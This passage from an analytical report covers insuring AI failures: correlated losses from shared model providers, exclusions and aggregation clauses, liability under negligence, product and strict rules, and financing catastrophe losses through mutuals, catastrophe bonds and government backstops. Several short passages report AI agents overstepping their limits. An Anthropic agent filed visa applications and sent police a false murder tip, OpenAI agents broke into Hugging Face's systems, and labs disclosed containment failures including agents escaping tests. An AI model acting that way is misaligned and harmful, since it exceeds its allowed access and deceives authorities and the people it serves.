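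Leung and colleagues identify two other differences. A hurricane starts outside the insured businesses, as a named storm on a known date, and its damage rises with measurable quantities such as wind speed. A model failure may have no clear beginning, and its severity has no accepted scale. Two insurers could reasonably disagree about whether a month of bad answers was one event, several, or the ordinary output of a poor model.

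A reinsurer has more than a century of storm records, but Trout and colleagues write that nobody systematically tracks what share of AI agents depends on the same three model providers. An insurer that asked its customers might get an incomplete answer, because many of them use models built into software they bought. The losses could also be spread across cyber, professional and general liability policies, so an insurer might take some time to realise that they had a common cause.

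Kevin Kalinich of Aon has said that insurers could absorb a very large loss at one company, but not "a systemic, correlated, aggregated risk" from a mistake by an AI provider. CSIS compares the problem to pandemics and to terrorism, which reinsurers withdrew from covering after large attacks. Pandemics are probably the better comparison because, like an AI provider's mistake, they can reach policyholders everywhere at once, while terrorists usually strike a few places at a time.

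### How insurers limit the damage

An insurer's most basic protection is an aggregate limit, the most a policy will pay for all claims in a year. It caps what the insurer owes a single customer whose agent keeps failing, but does little about accumulation, where many policyholders claim for the same failure. If one model failure affects 10,000 firms, each with a $1 million aggregate limit, the insurer could still owe up to $10 billion.

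The insurer could instead cap its total payout to all customers for any one model failure. Leung and colleagues expect insurers to introduce terms like this. With a cap of $500 million, the insurer in the example would need only $500 million available, and the premium would fall from $83,300 to about $4,200 per firm. But after a failure that cost every firm $1 million, each would receive $50,000, or 5% of its loss. The firms would be buying less insurance at the same price, about 8 cents per dollar of cover.

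An insurer could apply a sublimit, a lower cap on payouts, only to losses that start with a model provider. A $10 million policy might pay up to $1 million for those losses and up to the full $10 million for the customer's own mistakes. But a firm that lost $8 million because of a provider's faulty model would bear $7 million of it.

The strictest option is to exclude upstream failures, meaning faults at the company that supplies the model. Trout and colleagues recommend this for now, and would exclude hallucinations that originate in the model as well as outages and widespread defects. Their reasoning is sound for a defect that affects thousands of customers, but much less convincing for a single hallucination, which is an ordinary, independent loss and one of the main things buyers want AI insurance to cover. An exclusion limited to failures that affect many of a provider's customers would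 deal with accumulation and leave ordinary errors insured.

A broad exclusion can also leave customers bearing most of a loss, because developers' contracts limit how much customers can recover from the developer. The lender described earlier lost $40 million to a faulty update and recovered at best $2 million from the developer and $25 million from its insurer. With an upstream exclusion, the insurer would pay nothing and the lender would bear at least $38 million.

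Insurers may also struggle to apply the exclusion. If an agent gives bad advice, the cause could be the model, the customer's instructions to it, or an outdated document it consulted. Trout and colleagues warn that insurers often cannot tell which without detailed logs, so the exclusion would move the uncertainty from the policy to the claim.

Other terms, called aggregation clauses, determine whether related losses count as one claim or many. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, billions of dollars depended on whether the destruction of the Twin Towers was one event or two. Treating losses as a single claim can help or hurt the policyholder. Suppose a bank's policy has a $25,000 deductible and a $5 million limit for each claim, with an aggregate limit of $25 million. An AI agent then repeats an error that costs the bank $20 million in total.

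| How the $20 million loss arises | Insurer pays if it is one claim | Insurer pays if each customer is a separate claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 customers are owed $20,000 each | $5 million | Nothing, because each claim is below the deductible |
| 200 customers are owed $100,000 each | $5 million | $15 million |

Older tests for whether to group losses together look at time and place, which are little help when a model gives the same wrong answer in 40 countries over six months. Trout and colleagues suggest that policies define in advance what connects losses, for example whether errors caused by one bad set of training data count as a single loss.

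Insurers can also limit how many of their customers depend on the same model, much as a property insurer limits how many houses it covers on one stretch of coast. This doesn't make anyone's policy worse, but some firms may be unable to get one. Three companies hold 88% of the market, so an insurer that wanted no more than a tenth of its customers on any one provider's models would have to turn most businesses away.

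### Whether the danger is small for now

Trout and colleagues judge that accumulation risk from AI is currently low, or manageable through exclusions, but they expect this to change quickly. They argue that most businesses still use AI for fairly narrow tasks, and that the insurance market is too young for one failure to spread across many policies. This argument is convincing for specialist AI insurance. An insurer that has sold 20 policies with $25 million limits knows in advance that it can lose at most $500 million.

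The argument is weaker for the silent cover in older policies. Trout and colleagues themselves report that, as of March 2026, such cover made up more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents. Those policies have no upstream exclusion, and the insurers do not know how much they could owe. New exclusions are reducing this exposure by returning the losses to policyholders, which makes the risk "manageable" for insurers much more than for their customers.

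The absence of a disaster so far is weak evidence that one is unlikely. If a failure that hit most policyholders had a 1% chance each year, insurers would have had a 96% chance of seeing none in the four years from 2023 to 2026. If the chance were 10% a year, they would still have had about a 66% chance of seeing none.

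## Unsettled liability and companies that could not pay

Even if an insurer knew exactly how often a model fails and how many customers each failure affects, it might still not know what a liability policy will cost it. The policy covers what the policyholder legally owes, and courts have yet to decide who owes what for most harms involving general-purpose AI. Even under a clear rule, a victim might go uncompensated if the liable company can't pay.

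### One injury under three rules

Suppose a pharmacy chain runs a chatbot built on a general-purpose model. A customer asks whether two medicines are safe to take together, the chatbot wrongly answers yes, and the customer suffers a permanent brain injury that costs $3 million in care and lost earnings. The customer sues both the pharmacy and the model's developer.

To win a negligence claim, the customer must prove that a defendant took less care than a reasonable company would have, and that this caused the injury. Negligence is easier to prove against the pharmacy, because a court can ask whether a pharmacist ever checked the chatbot's answers. Courts have not settled what standard of care applies to the developer. If its model gives dangerous advice about medicines once in 100,000 answers and human pharmacists do so once in 10,000, a court may hesitate to call the developer careless.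 The customer could reply that another month of testing would have caught the error, but to prove this, they would need the developer's test records and an expert to interpret them.

Causation is also hard to prove. A model can answer the same question differently each time, so an expert may be unable to reproduce the mistake. The developer may also have retired that version before the trial, or could blame the way the pharmacy set up the chatbot. Tran argues that the opacity of AI systems and the number of companies behind them put claimants at a lasting disadvantage when it comes to evidence.

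Product liability depends on whether the product was defective, so the customer may not have to prove carelessness. But American courts have often refused to treat information as a product. In 1991 a federal appeals court ruled against two people who needed liver transplants after relying on a mushroom guide, reasoning that product liability law covers objects and not the ideas in a book. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida treated an app as a product and let product liability claims go ahead against the chatbot company Character.AI over the death of a 14-year-old. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court ruled on whether the app was a product.

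The customer would also have to show a defect, which in many states means pointing to a reasonable alternative design. An engineer can point to a stronger fuel tank for a car, but an expert on a language model would have to show that different training would have prevented this answer without making the model worse at other things. The developer could also argue that it only supplied a component, since under American law the maker of a sound general-purpose part generally isn't liable for what a customer builds with it.

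In its purest form, strict liability, the rule for nuclear operators, does not require proof of a defect either. *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea* (Kahn, 2026) gives the example of a tiger, whose owner must pay for any injury it causes, however good the cage was. Under this rule, the pharmacy's customer would have to prove only that the chatbot's advice led to the injury. Even that could be difficult if a doctor had already approved the same two medicines. American courts mostly reserve strict liability for wild animals and unusually dangerous activities such as blasting, so applying it to a pharmacy chatbot would probably require a new statute.

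The table shows what 100 such injuries might cost the developer's insurer. The chances are invented.

| Rule | What the customer must prove about the developer | Chance that the developer pays | Expected cost of 100 injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Carelessness that caused the injury | 10% | $30 million |
| Product liability | A defect that caused the injury | 30% | $90 million |
| Strict liability | Only that the model caused the injury | 90% | $270 million |

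The number of injuries is the same in every row, but the amount the insurer owes varies ninefold. An insurer that thought each rule equally likely would expect to pay $130 million, which is more than it would owe under the first two rules and less than half of what it would owe under the third. Selling more policies would not spread this risk, because one court ruling could apply to all of them.

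### How insurers cope with unsettled law

Insurers already sell AI liability policies, so unsettled law is not a complete barrier. They can do so partly because policy limits cap their losses, and partly because they can write cover on a "claims-made" basis, where a policy covers only claims that arrive while it is in force. If a court adopts a harsher rule, the insurer can raise its price or stop selling when its claims-made policies come up for renewal, so it is exposed to the new rule for months instead of decades.

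This protects the insurer better than the customer. After a bad ruling, a developer could be left with an expired policy, no insurer willing to sell it a new one, and people still suing over mistakes from two years ago. Legal uncertainty therefore explains high prices, low limits and short commitments better than it explains a complete absence of insurance.

More lawsuits should eventually make the law clearer. The cumulative number of American lawsuits over generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025, according to Testudo figures cited by CSIS. Kovacs's *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (2026) reports that OpenAI now faces a suit over attacks by its agents. Anthropic has warned investors that liability for autonomous AI is an open legal question. Reuters' *Anthropic Says Rogue AI Agents Pose Uncertain Legal Risk For Company* (2026) describes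 the possible exposure as vast and unknown.

Some legal claims avoid the difficult questions about defects. In October 2026 eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, alleging that it had misled consumers about how safe ChatGPT was, particularly for children. Neely (2026, *Safety claims are becoming legal claims (Anthropic and AP)*) points out that the case concerns what the company told the public, not whether the model is dangerous. An insurer that had carefully tested the model could still have missed this risk, because it came from the company's advertising.

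### When the user is a criminal

Suppose a thief uses a model to write malicious software and steals $10 million from a hospital. The police never find the thief, so the hospital sues the model's developer.

Courts often treat a deliberate crime as breaking the chain of causation between an earlier mistake and the harm. They make exceptions when the crime was foreseeable and the defendant had a duty to guard against it. A hotel that ignores a series of break-ins, for example, may have to compensate the next guest who gets robbed.

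AI developers can hardly call misuse unforeseeable. According to WDBO (2026), Anthropic's researchers found that spyware vendors, state-sponsored propaganda groups and others misused Claude between December 2025 and August 2026. In one case, someone asked Claude to help make a virus more harmful. Publishing such findings helps other companies defend themselves, but a claimant's lawyer could use them to argue that the developer knew what to expect. A developer that published nothing might look more innocent in court, which gives developers a bad incentive to withhold their findings.

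How much the developer owes could also depend on a state's rules for sharing liability. Suppose a jury puts 90% of the fault on the thief and 10% on the developer. The developer would owe the hospital $1 million in a state where each wrongdoer pays only its own share, but $10 million in a state that lets the victim collect everything from any wrongdoer, because nobody can collect from the thief.

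Insurers already cover crimes such as burglary and ransomware, but criminal misuse of general-purpose AI is harder to insure. A burglary insurer can inspect the building it covers, while an AI developer's insurer would be covering harm by any of millions of users to victims it knows nothing about. Criminals also pick the easiest tool. If two developers strengthen their safeguards and a third does nothing, the third may attract more criminals, and its insurer's past claims will then be a poor guide to next year's.

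Models with openly available weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) are a harder case still. Users can run them on their own computers and remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot close their accounts. Kahn warns that strict liability could curtail open-source AI. This seems likely, since a developer that gives its model away has no revenue from users to pay for the harm they cause.

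### The law in Europe

In September 2022, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. Under certain conditions, courts could also have presumed that a defendant's fault had caused what the system did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and formally withdrew it that October.

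Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* reports the concerns of Kai Zenner, an aide in the European Parliament who had supported the directive. He accepts that insurers can help make AI safer but warns that the lack of EU rules may hurt small European companies, which mostly use other companies' AI. If insurance becomes very expensive or unavailable, these companies may be put off using AI.

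The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and member states must write it into their national laws. It expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Courts can order the maker to disclose evidence. They can also presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the injury, when technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely.

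The pharmacy's customer would have a much better case under this directive than under ordinary negligence law. The customer could also claim directly against the developer, because the directive covers makers of defective components, and no contract can remove that right. The developer would still have a defence if scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, unless the country concerned has removed that defence. It is unclear how courts will apply this defence when a developer knows that its model sometimes produces false information but cannot tell when it will.

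The directive does little for businesses. It covers death, injury, and damage to property or data, unless the owner uses it only for work. It would not have helped PocketOS with its deleted database, the lender with its bad loans, or the exporter whose sale fell through. An insurer selling cover in Europe will therefore have a clearer rule for bodily injury than for the financial losses that worry most deployers.

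### The law in the United States

The United States has no federal liability law for AI, and the bills in Congress take opposing approaches. The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in 2025, would protect developers from many lawsuits over errors when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their products. In return, developers would have to publish certain technical information about their models. The AI LEAD Act, from Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would treat AI systems as products and let injured people sue in federal court. In the pharmacy case, the AI LEAD Act would strengthen the customer's claim. The RISE Act might protect the developer if a pharmacist had used the chatbot, but probably not if the customer had used it alone.

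Neither bill has become law. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reported on 30 November that American AI legislation had largely stalled. Democrats, who have shown more interest in regulating AI, take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, but President Trump could veto what they pass. Any bill that the present Congress does not pass will have to be reintroduced.

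Some state proposals would give developers some legal protection for passing an outside check. California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI models, and given developers of certified models a defence against claims for personal injury and property damage. The bill stalled in a Senate committee that May. Similar ideas have come up in Connecticut and Ohio. CSIS wants governments to license independent verification organisations so that insurers can see what they are covering.

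Certification appeals to insurers because a certificate is easy to check. If certification cuts the developer's chance of losing the pharmacy case from 10% to 4%, the expected cost of 100 such injuries falls from $30 million to $12 million, and the insurer can charge certified developers less without inspecting their models itself. But if certification does not make the model safer, the same 100 people still get hurt, and the whole $18 million saving comes from them or from whoever else compensates them. The case for such a law therefore depends on how good the checks are, and a verifier that developers choose and pay for has a reason to be lenient.

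The federal government has put some of the cost on developers without waiting for the courts. In October 2026, after Anthropic disclosed that one of its agents had tried to fill in visa applications and had sent police a false tip about a murder, the White House ordered leading developers to disclose any such incidents immediately. According to Kahn, it also ordered them to help affected organisations repair the damage. This help could be very valuable to a victim, though the order probably doesn't create a right to compensation enforceable in court.

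### Where Anthropic stands

A draft federal bill that Anthropic had shared with congressional offices leaked in October 2026. Anthony Cimino, the head of Anthropic's federal affairs team, said the draft "preserves the role of state common law on liability" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). Common law here means the rules on negligence and similar wrongs that state judges have built up case by case. Cimino added that the draft's risk threshold would not absolve companies of liability.

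Anthropic's leaked AI safety bill would have overridden some state laws on AI safety, but it would not have shielded the company from lawsuits, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). The bill would also have left insurers with 50 sets of state rules. Stanciuc reports that critics thought it would make a dangerous model too hard to stop and that Anthropic has promised a revision, so the bill may change.

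*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, a November 2026 essay by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026), sets out five principles for prevention: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded outside evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and controls on the pace of development. Webindia123's *Anthropic delays next AI model by six weeks* (2026) reports that his proposals would require companies to assess the risks of a new frontier model before training it or using it internally, and to disclose serious incidents publicly.

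Duties like these could affect lawsuits even if the statute did not mention compensation. In many American states, breaking a safety law is evidence of negligence or is enough to establish it. If the law required a risk assessment and the developer had skipped it, an injured person would no longer have to persuade a jury that a reasonable developer would have done one. If the developer had done the assessment, an insurer could read it before quoting a price.

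### A company that can lose only what it has

Even if courts settled every question about liability and held developers liable for all the harm their models cause, developers might still be too careless. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), by the economist Steven Shavell, explains why. A company that cannot pay the damages a court could award is "judgment-proof", and the threat of damages beyond its means gives it no further reason to be careful.

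A developer worth $50 billion might have a model with a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $500 billion of harm. The expected harm is $500 million a year, but the owners can lose no more than $50 billion, so their expected loss is only $50 million a year. A safety programme that halved the risk at a cost of $100 million a year would prevent $250 million of expected harm a year, so society should want it. But because it would reduce the owners' expected loss by only $25 million a year, they have a financial reason to turn it down.

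The programme's value to the developer depends on the liability rule. Under strict liability, the developer pays for a disaster whether or not it has bought the programme, so the programme is worth $25 million to it. Under negligence, a developer that has taken proper care owes nothing, so buying the programme removes the whole $50 million. A programme costing $40 million would therefore be worth buying under negligence but not under strict liability. Negligence has this advantage only if courts can tell what proper care is, and for AI they have little basis for deciding.

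Owners also have reasons for caution that do not depend on lawsuits. A disaster could drive away customers and bring in regulators, and the people running the company may not want to hurt anyone. Shavell's argument covers only how much of the legal incentive disappears, so we can't use it alone to predict how careless a company will be.

### How well the argument fits today's developers

The largest developers are worth far more than $50 billion. Investors valued OpenAI at $500 billion in October 2025 and Anthropic at $380 billion in February 2026. Google's parent, Alphabet, is worth trillions. With the company worth $380 billion, Anthropic's owners would have reason to weigh 76% of a $500 billion harm, much more than the 10% that the owners of a $50 billion company would.

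Developers themselves discuss losses on that scale. In September 2026 Amodei warned that a swarm of AI agents could take over much of the internet and cause "hundreds of billions of dollars in damage" (quoted in Trent, 2026, *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*). The owners of the largest developers could lose a good deal in such a case, but they would have reason to weigh only a small part of the harm from a disaster as costly as the COVID-19 pandemic. If that harm came to $20 trillion, Anthropic's $380 billion valuation would be less than 2% of it.

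These valuations overstate what victims could collect, because they mostly reflect profits that investors hope for in future, and those hopes would shrink after a catastrophe. In August 2026 Anthropic was on course for $65 billion in annual revenue (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI*). A full year of that revenue, with nothing spent on its own costs, would cover only 13% of a $500 billion loss. The largest developers therefore have enough at stake to be deterred by most lawsuits, but probably not enough cash to compensate everyone after a very large disaster.

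Shavell's argument applies most clearly to smaller companies, such as start-ups that build agents on other companies' models and developers that release open weights and earn little from them. Character.AI had filed for bankruptcy by mid-October 2026, though not necessarily because of lawsuits, and anyone with an unpaid claim against it would now have to compete with its other creditors. A rule that shifted liability from large developers to small deployers would make the problem worse. Kahn raises the opposite danger, that strict liability could push developers into their customers' businesses. A developer that has to pay for a pharmacy chatbot's mistakes may decide to run the chatbot itself.

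### Charging for near misses

Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that courts should award punitive damages, meaning damages beyond the victim's loss, when an AI system causes harm that could easily have been catastrophic. Developers would then pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens.

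Suppose a type of system has a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm, an expected harm of $100 million a year. No developer could pay $1 trillion. But suppose the same fault is 100 times as likely to cause a near miss, such as an agent that breaks out of a test and does $100 million of damage before somebody stops it. If a court adds $10 billion to the damages for each near miss, the developer expects to pay an extra 1% of $10 billion, or $100 million, a year. That equals the expected harm from the catastrophe, and a company worth $50 billion could pay the added $10 billion.

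Recent events fit Weil's proposal quite well. OpenAI's agents did limited damage when they broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, but the same failure in a more capable model might have been far worse. LawAI (2026) lists serious containment failures that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed within a few weeks that summer. In an ordinary lawsuit over one of these failures, the developer would be liable only for the damage done, but under Weil's proposal it would also be liable for the damage it had risked.

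The main difficulty is estimating that risk. If the court put the chance of catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, the award would rise from $10 billion to $100 billion and bankrupt the company. Experts' estimates differ by more than this factor of ten. The US Supreme Court has also said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation for the actual harm, and even $10 billion is 100 times the $100 million in this example. The method also fails if no near miss precedes the catastrophe.

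Weil's proposal could give developers a better reason to be careful but make it harder for them to buy insurance. California and New York are among the states that do not let insurance pay punitive damages, because the insurer would then bear the punishment. Many policies elsewhere exclude them. A developer might have to pay the $10 billion itself, and a small one would go bankrupt, which brings back the problem Weil set out to solve. A legislature could allow insurance for these awards, reasoning that they put a price on risk rather than punish malice. But an insurer would then have to predict both how often near misses will happen and how a court will imagine the disasters that didn't follow.

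### A duty to insure

A judgment-proof company has little reason to buy full insurance, even at a fair price. The developer worth $50 billion would have to pay at least $500 million a year for a policy covering the whole $500 billion. Without the policy, its owners would expect to lose $50 million a year. The other $450 million would protect victims the company could not have paid. Low demand from developers is therefore partly a result of the law, and it would persist even if insurers had enough data and capital.

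A legal duty to insure would change this, because a developer would have to buy the cover or stop operating. It could also restore the developer's incentive to be careful. If the insurer knew that the $100 million safety programme halved the risk, it could cut the premium by $250 million, and the developer would save money by adopting the programme.

The effect of an insurance mandate depends heavily on the amount of cover it requires. No insurer could sell a $500 billion policy, so requiring one would in practice ban the developer's business. A requirement of $50 million would be easy to meet and would change almost nothing for a large developer. The law would also have to stop developers from meeting the requirement with a policy from their own captive insurer. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* proposes a mandate that concentrates on catastrophic risks and bars pure captives, and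 warns against a broad and shallow one.

Governments have imposed similar duties outside AI. Massachusetts made car owners buy liability insurance in 1927, and every other state except New Hampshire eventually followed, according to CSIS. Oil tankers need liability cover to dock at nearly all major oil terminals. California requires companies that test driverless cars on its roads to show that they can pay $5 million in damages. In 2020 the European Parliament asked for compulsory insurance for operators of high-risk AI, with liability for deaths and injuries capped at €2 million, but the Commission never turned this into a legislative proposal.

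No jurisdiction appears to require developers of general-purpose AI models to carry liability insurance. For now, pressure to buy it comes mainly from customers. CSIS notes that businesses routinely refuse to deal with suppliers without proof of insurance, so a large bank could demand a policy from a start-up that sells it an AI agent. The bank would have much less power over a leading developer, and no reason to insist on cover for strangers whom the developer's model might harm.

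## Proposals for financing catastrophic AI losses

Specialist insurers pay at most about $50 million on an AI policy, and private insurers will probably offer very little cover for AI catastrophes that cost more than about $50 billion. Several proposals would raise more money from developers, investors or taxpayers, but nobody has yet put any of them into practice for catastrophic AI losses. Cristian Trout, who works for AIUC, a company that sells AI insurance, wrote or led most of the detailed proposals, so they are less independent of one another than a reader might assume from the number of papers.

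### A mutual owned by developers

Trout and colleagues suggest that the leading developers form a mutual, a not-for-profit insurer through which they would cover one another's catastrophic losses. They point to NEIL, the mutual that insures American nuclear operators. Outside insurers often cannot tell a careful developer from a careless one, but a mutual could draw on its members' knowledge. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* suggests that developers could lend the mutual their engineers, and that its premiums would be lower because it would return any surplus to its members.

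A mutual can also need less money than its members would need separately. Suppose five developers each want $2 billion of cover, and each has a 1% chance a year of a loss that large. Without a mutual, each would have to set aside $2 billion. If their losses are independent, two or more developers will have such a loss in the same year only about once in 1,000 years. A mutual holding $2 billion can therefore nearly always pay in full, and each member contributes only $400 million.

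Now suppose that criminals discover an attack that works on all five companies' models, and each company loses $2 billion. The mutual can pay each company only the $400 million it put in, so the companies are no better off than if they had kept their money.

An accident at one of the 95 reactors in the nuclear industry's pool does no physical damage to most of the others, so their owners can usually go on selling electricity and pay what they owe. AI developers depend much more on one another's reputations. Trout and colleagues write that an "AI Three Mile Island" would hurt all developers, and count this as a reason for them to police each other. It is also a reason to doubt that they could pay, because a disaster that used up the mutual's money might drive away every member's customers and investors just as the mutual asked its members for more.

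A law could make developers share losses even without a mutual. Under what Trout and colleagues call residual liability, if a disaster bankrupted the company responsible, the rest of the industry would owe the victims whatever that company could not pay. This would help victims, but it could ruin a careful developer over a disaster caused by a rival it had no power to inspect.

A mutual could bring in outside money by buying reinsurance. Trout and colleagues consider such partnerships critical, but do not expect traditional insurers and reinsurers to supply most of the capacity. A mutual would therefore be most useful for losses of up to a few billion dollars that hit one developer at a time.

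### Catastrophe bonds

A catastrophe bond raises money from investors, who have far more than insurers do. The company that wants protection (the sponsor) sets up a separate legal entity, called a special purpose vehicle, to hold the investors' money. For example, a three-year bond might raise $100 million to cover a disaster that has a 3% chance of happening each year.

1. Investors pay $100 million into the vehicle, which keeps it in safe assets such as Treasury bills. This money is the collateral.
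2. Each year the sponsor pays a coupon of 12%, or $12 million. Investors receive this on top of the interest from the safe assets.
3. If an event meets the contract's definition of a disaster (the trigger), the vehicle pays the $100 million to the sponsor, and the investors lose it.
4. If no such event happens in three years, the investors get their $100 million back.

Investors expect to lose an average of $3 million a year, so the coupon is four times the expected loss. The extra $9 million compensates them for the chance of losing everything, which is about 9% over the three years. The sponsor gets unusually secure protection because the full $100 million is in the vehicle before anything goes wrong, whereas payment from a mutual may depend on whether the other members are still solvent.

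A catastrophe bond's security is expensive because each dollar of cover needs a dollar of collateral, while an insurer can back many policies with the same capital.

AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes catastrophe bonds for AI developers. Each developer would pay a base coupon plus a surcharge tied to its score in a "Catastrophic Risk Index", which would combine independent assessments of its safety practices. The proposal assumes an expected loss of 2% a year and a coupon of 10% to 14%, or five to seven times the expected loss. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, their payments could support $350 million to $500 million of cover. The proposal suggests the market could grow to $3 billion to $5 billion within years.

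Even $500 million would cover less than 1% of a $60 billion loss. The safety surcharge would also be too small at first to matter much to a large developer. If it ranged from zero to 4% on a $100 million bond, the least safe developer would pay only $4 million a year more than the safest. According to AI Frontiers, leading developers already spend hundreds of millions a year on safety research and compliance. For the surcharge to work as intended, the index would have to measure the risk of a catastrophe, and nobody has yet shown that safety scores predict losses.

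Choosing a trigger is harder than setting the coupon. A bond that paid when a court awarded damages would match the developer's actual liability, but a lawsuit could take years. A bond could pay faster if its trigger were a measurable event, such as an AI system gaining unauthorized access to more than a set amount of resources. But such an event might cause no harm, and the bond would not pay for a disaster that happened without one. A third kind of bond could pay once AI losses across the industry passed a set amount. This would avoid disputes over which developer was to blame, but someone would still have to decide which losses AI had caused.

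AI Frontiers suggests combining two triggers: a technical failure would move investors' money into escrow, and a court ruling would release it. Victims would still have to wait for the ruling, but investors could not take their money back in the meantime.

Investors like hurricane bonds partly because hurricanes have little effect on the stock market. An AI disaster large enough to trigger a bond would probably also reduce the value of AI company shares, which many of the same investors own. AI Frontiers points out that investors could protect themselves by betting against technology shares. This would cost money, so they would probably want a higher coupon.

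Investors also know much less than the developer about how likely a disaster is. Trout and colleagues argue that this limits how much a bond's price can reveal about the risk, and that someone would still have to do the expensive work of assessing it. AI Frontiers argues that a failure to sell the bonds would suggest that the danger was greater than developers or regulators had assumed. But investors could also stay away because they did not understand the trigger or feared that the developer was hiding something.

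Cyber insurers have already tried catastrophe bonds, with modest results. Artemis' *Catastrophe bond ILS market report Q4 2025* (2026) put the main market for these bonds, which is open only to large institutional investors, at $60.7 billion at the end of 2025. Cyber bonds made up $1.235 billion of that, or about 2%, according to figures Artemis reported from the rating agency AM Best. That was up from $785 million a year earlier, but Trout and colleagues estimate that bonds still provide only about 0.5% of cyber cover.

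The cyber bond market may not keep growing at that rate. The largest cyber bond so far provides the insurer Beazley with $300 million, but Artemis reported that S&P analysts thought two early sponsors, Axis Capital and Swiss Re, were unlikely to renew their bonds. By September 2026, no new cyber bonds had appeared in the main market that year, because ordinary reinsurance was cheap (Evans, 2026, *ILS will return to the cyber conversation in time*). The same article describes AI risk as a factor for the future.

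Terrorism bonds have been even slower to arrive. The first catastrophe bond to cover terrorism in the United States came nearly 25 years after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and gave the insurer AXA XL $67.5 million of protection (Evans 2026, *AXA XL's new catastrophe bond*). No developer or insurer appears to have issued a catastrophe bond for AI risk, and any such bond would probably be small.

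### Compulsory insurance with capped liability

Mutuals and bonds both need developers who want to buy protection, but a developer that could not pay for a disaster anyway has little financial reason to insure against one. Trout argued in 2024 that governments should make insurance compulsory and hold developers strictly and exclusively liable, up to a cap, for a defined class of catastrophic events.

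Suppose a power company connects an AI agent to its grid controls and stops requiring a human to approve each action. The agent then causes a week-long blackout. Under Trout's proposal, if the blackout met the definition, its victims would sue the developer of the underlying model without having to prove that the developer had been careless. The developer's insurer would know that it had to pay. As with nuclear plants, other companies' insurers would not need to hold capital against the same claims.

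Trout and colleagues explain that exclusive liability usually restricts only whom the victims can sue. After paying them, the developer could generally still try to recover the money from the power company, since the power company removed the safeguard. The power company might even have promised by contract to indemnify the developer.

Trout defends the cap by arguing that bankruptcy already limits what a developer can pay. If lawmakers set the cap well above that amount and required insurance, victims could recover more than they can now. How much more depends on how much insurance the law requires. Trout's 2025 paper *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* suggests at least about $2 billion for each of the few most advanced developers. If the cap were $200 billion, a $2 billion policy would cover 1% of the developer's possible liability, and victims would depend on the developer's own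 assets for the rest.

Even $2 billion of cover would be hard to find, though Anthropic could afford the premium. Based on conversations with insurers, Trout expects that a few might sell a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover for a yearly premium of about 6% to 10% of the limit. Typical cyber premiums are 0.05% to 0.5% of the limit. He expects the market to fail for policies much above $500 million. At 10%, a $2 billion policy would cost $200 million a year, so the insurer would break even, before expenses, if it paid the full limit once every ten years.

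Trout proposes that governments put pressure on both AI developers and insurers by encouraging developers to form a mutual and threatening to set up a joint underwriting association if they do not. In such an association, insurers jointly cover a risk that the ordinary market will not take, and the government can force them to take part. It would avoid the main weakness of a developers' mutual, because most of the insurers' money would come from businesses such as car and home insurance. But it would make insurers back a risk they had chosen to avoid, and Trout expects it to charge developers substantially more than a mutual would.

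Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, has also called on governments to make AI companies buy liability insurance, as nuclear operators must. CSIS takes the idea seriously but notes that nuclear law covers about 100 reactors, all at known sites and under one regulator. Businesses, by contrast, have built general-purpose models into millions of processes in every part of the economy. A regulator could still easily list the leading developers and require them to buy insurance, but deciding which losses the insurance should pay for would be much harder.

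### Two kinds of government backstop

CSIS recommends that Congress prepare a three-layer backstop like the one for nuclear power. Private insurance would pay first, then a pool funded by the industry, and then the government. CSIS suggests about $500 million for the first layer and low tens of billions for the second. It credits these figures to Trout and colleagues, who give similar figures for nuclear power but call the proportions in their own AI scheme illustrative. The figures are therefore a useful starting point for an example, but not an estimate of what AI needs.

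Suppose an AI failure causes $60 billion of damage. Private insurance pays the first $0.5 billion, and a pool funded by five developers, at $4 billion each, pays the next $20 billion. That leaves $39.5 billion, about two-thirds of the loss, for the government to cover. If the government has not committed itself in advance, the victims have to wait to find out whether it will pay.

The developers' $20 billion would be less secure than the nuclear industry's $15 billion. If the developer whose model had failed went bankrupt and could not pay, the AI pool would lose 20% of its money, compared with about 1% for the nuclear pool if the owner of one reactor could not pay. The amount left for the government would then rise to $43.5 billion. Developers could prevent this by paying into the pool in advance, but if investors wanted an 8% annual return, setting aside $4 billion would cost each developer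 $320 million a year.

Under the federal terrorism programme, by contrast, the government shares losses with insurers once they have paid their deductibles. If Congress created an AI programme with the same rules, and insurers' policies covered the whole $60 billion, the result would depend on how widely the loss was spread.

If a $60 billion loss fell on insurers with $100 billion of eligible premiums between them, their deductibles would total $20 billion. The government would pay 80% of the other $40 billion, or $32 billion. But if the loss fell on all insurers in proportion to their premiums, which came to $327 billion in 2025, the deductibles would total about $65 billion. That is more than the loss, so the government would pay nothing.

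| Who first pays the $60 billion | Nuclear model | Terrorism model, loss falls on some insurers | Terrorism model, loss falls on all insurers |
|---|---|---|---|
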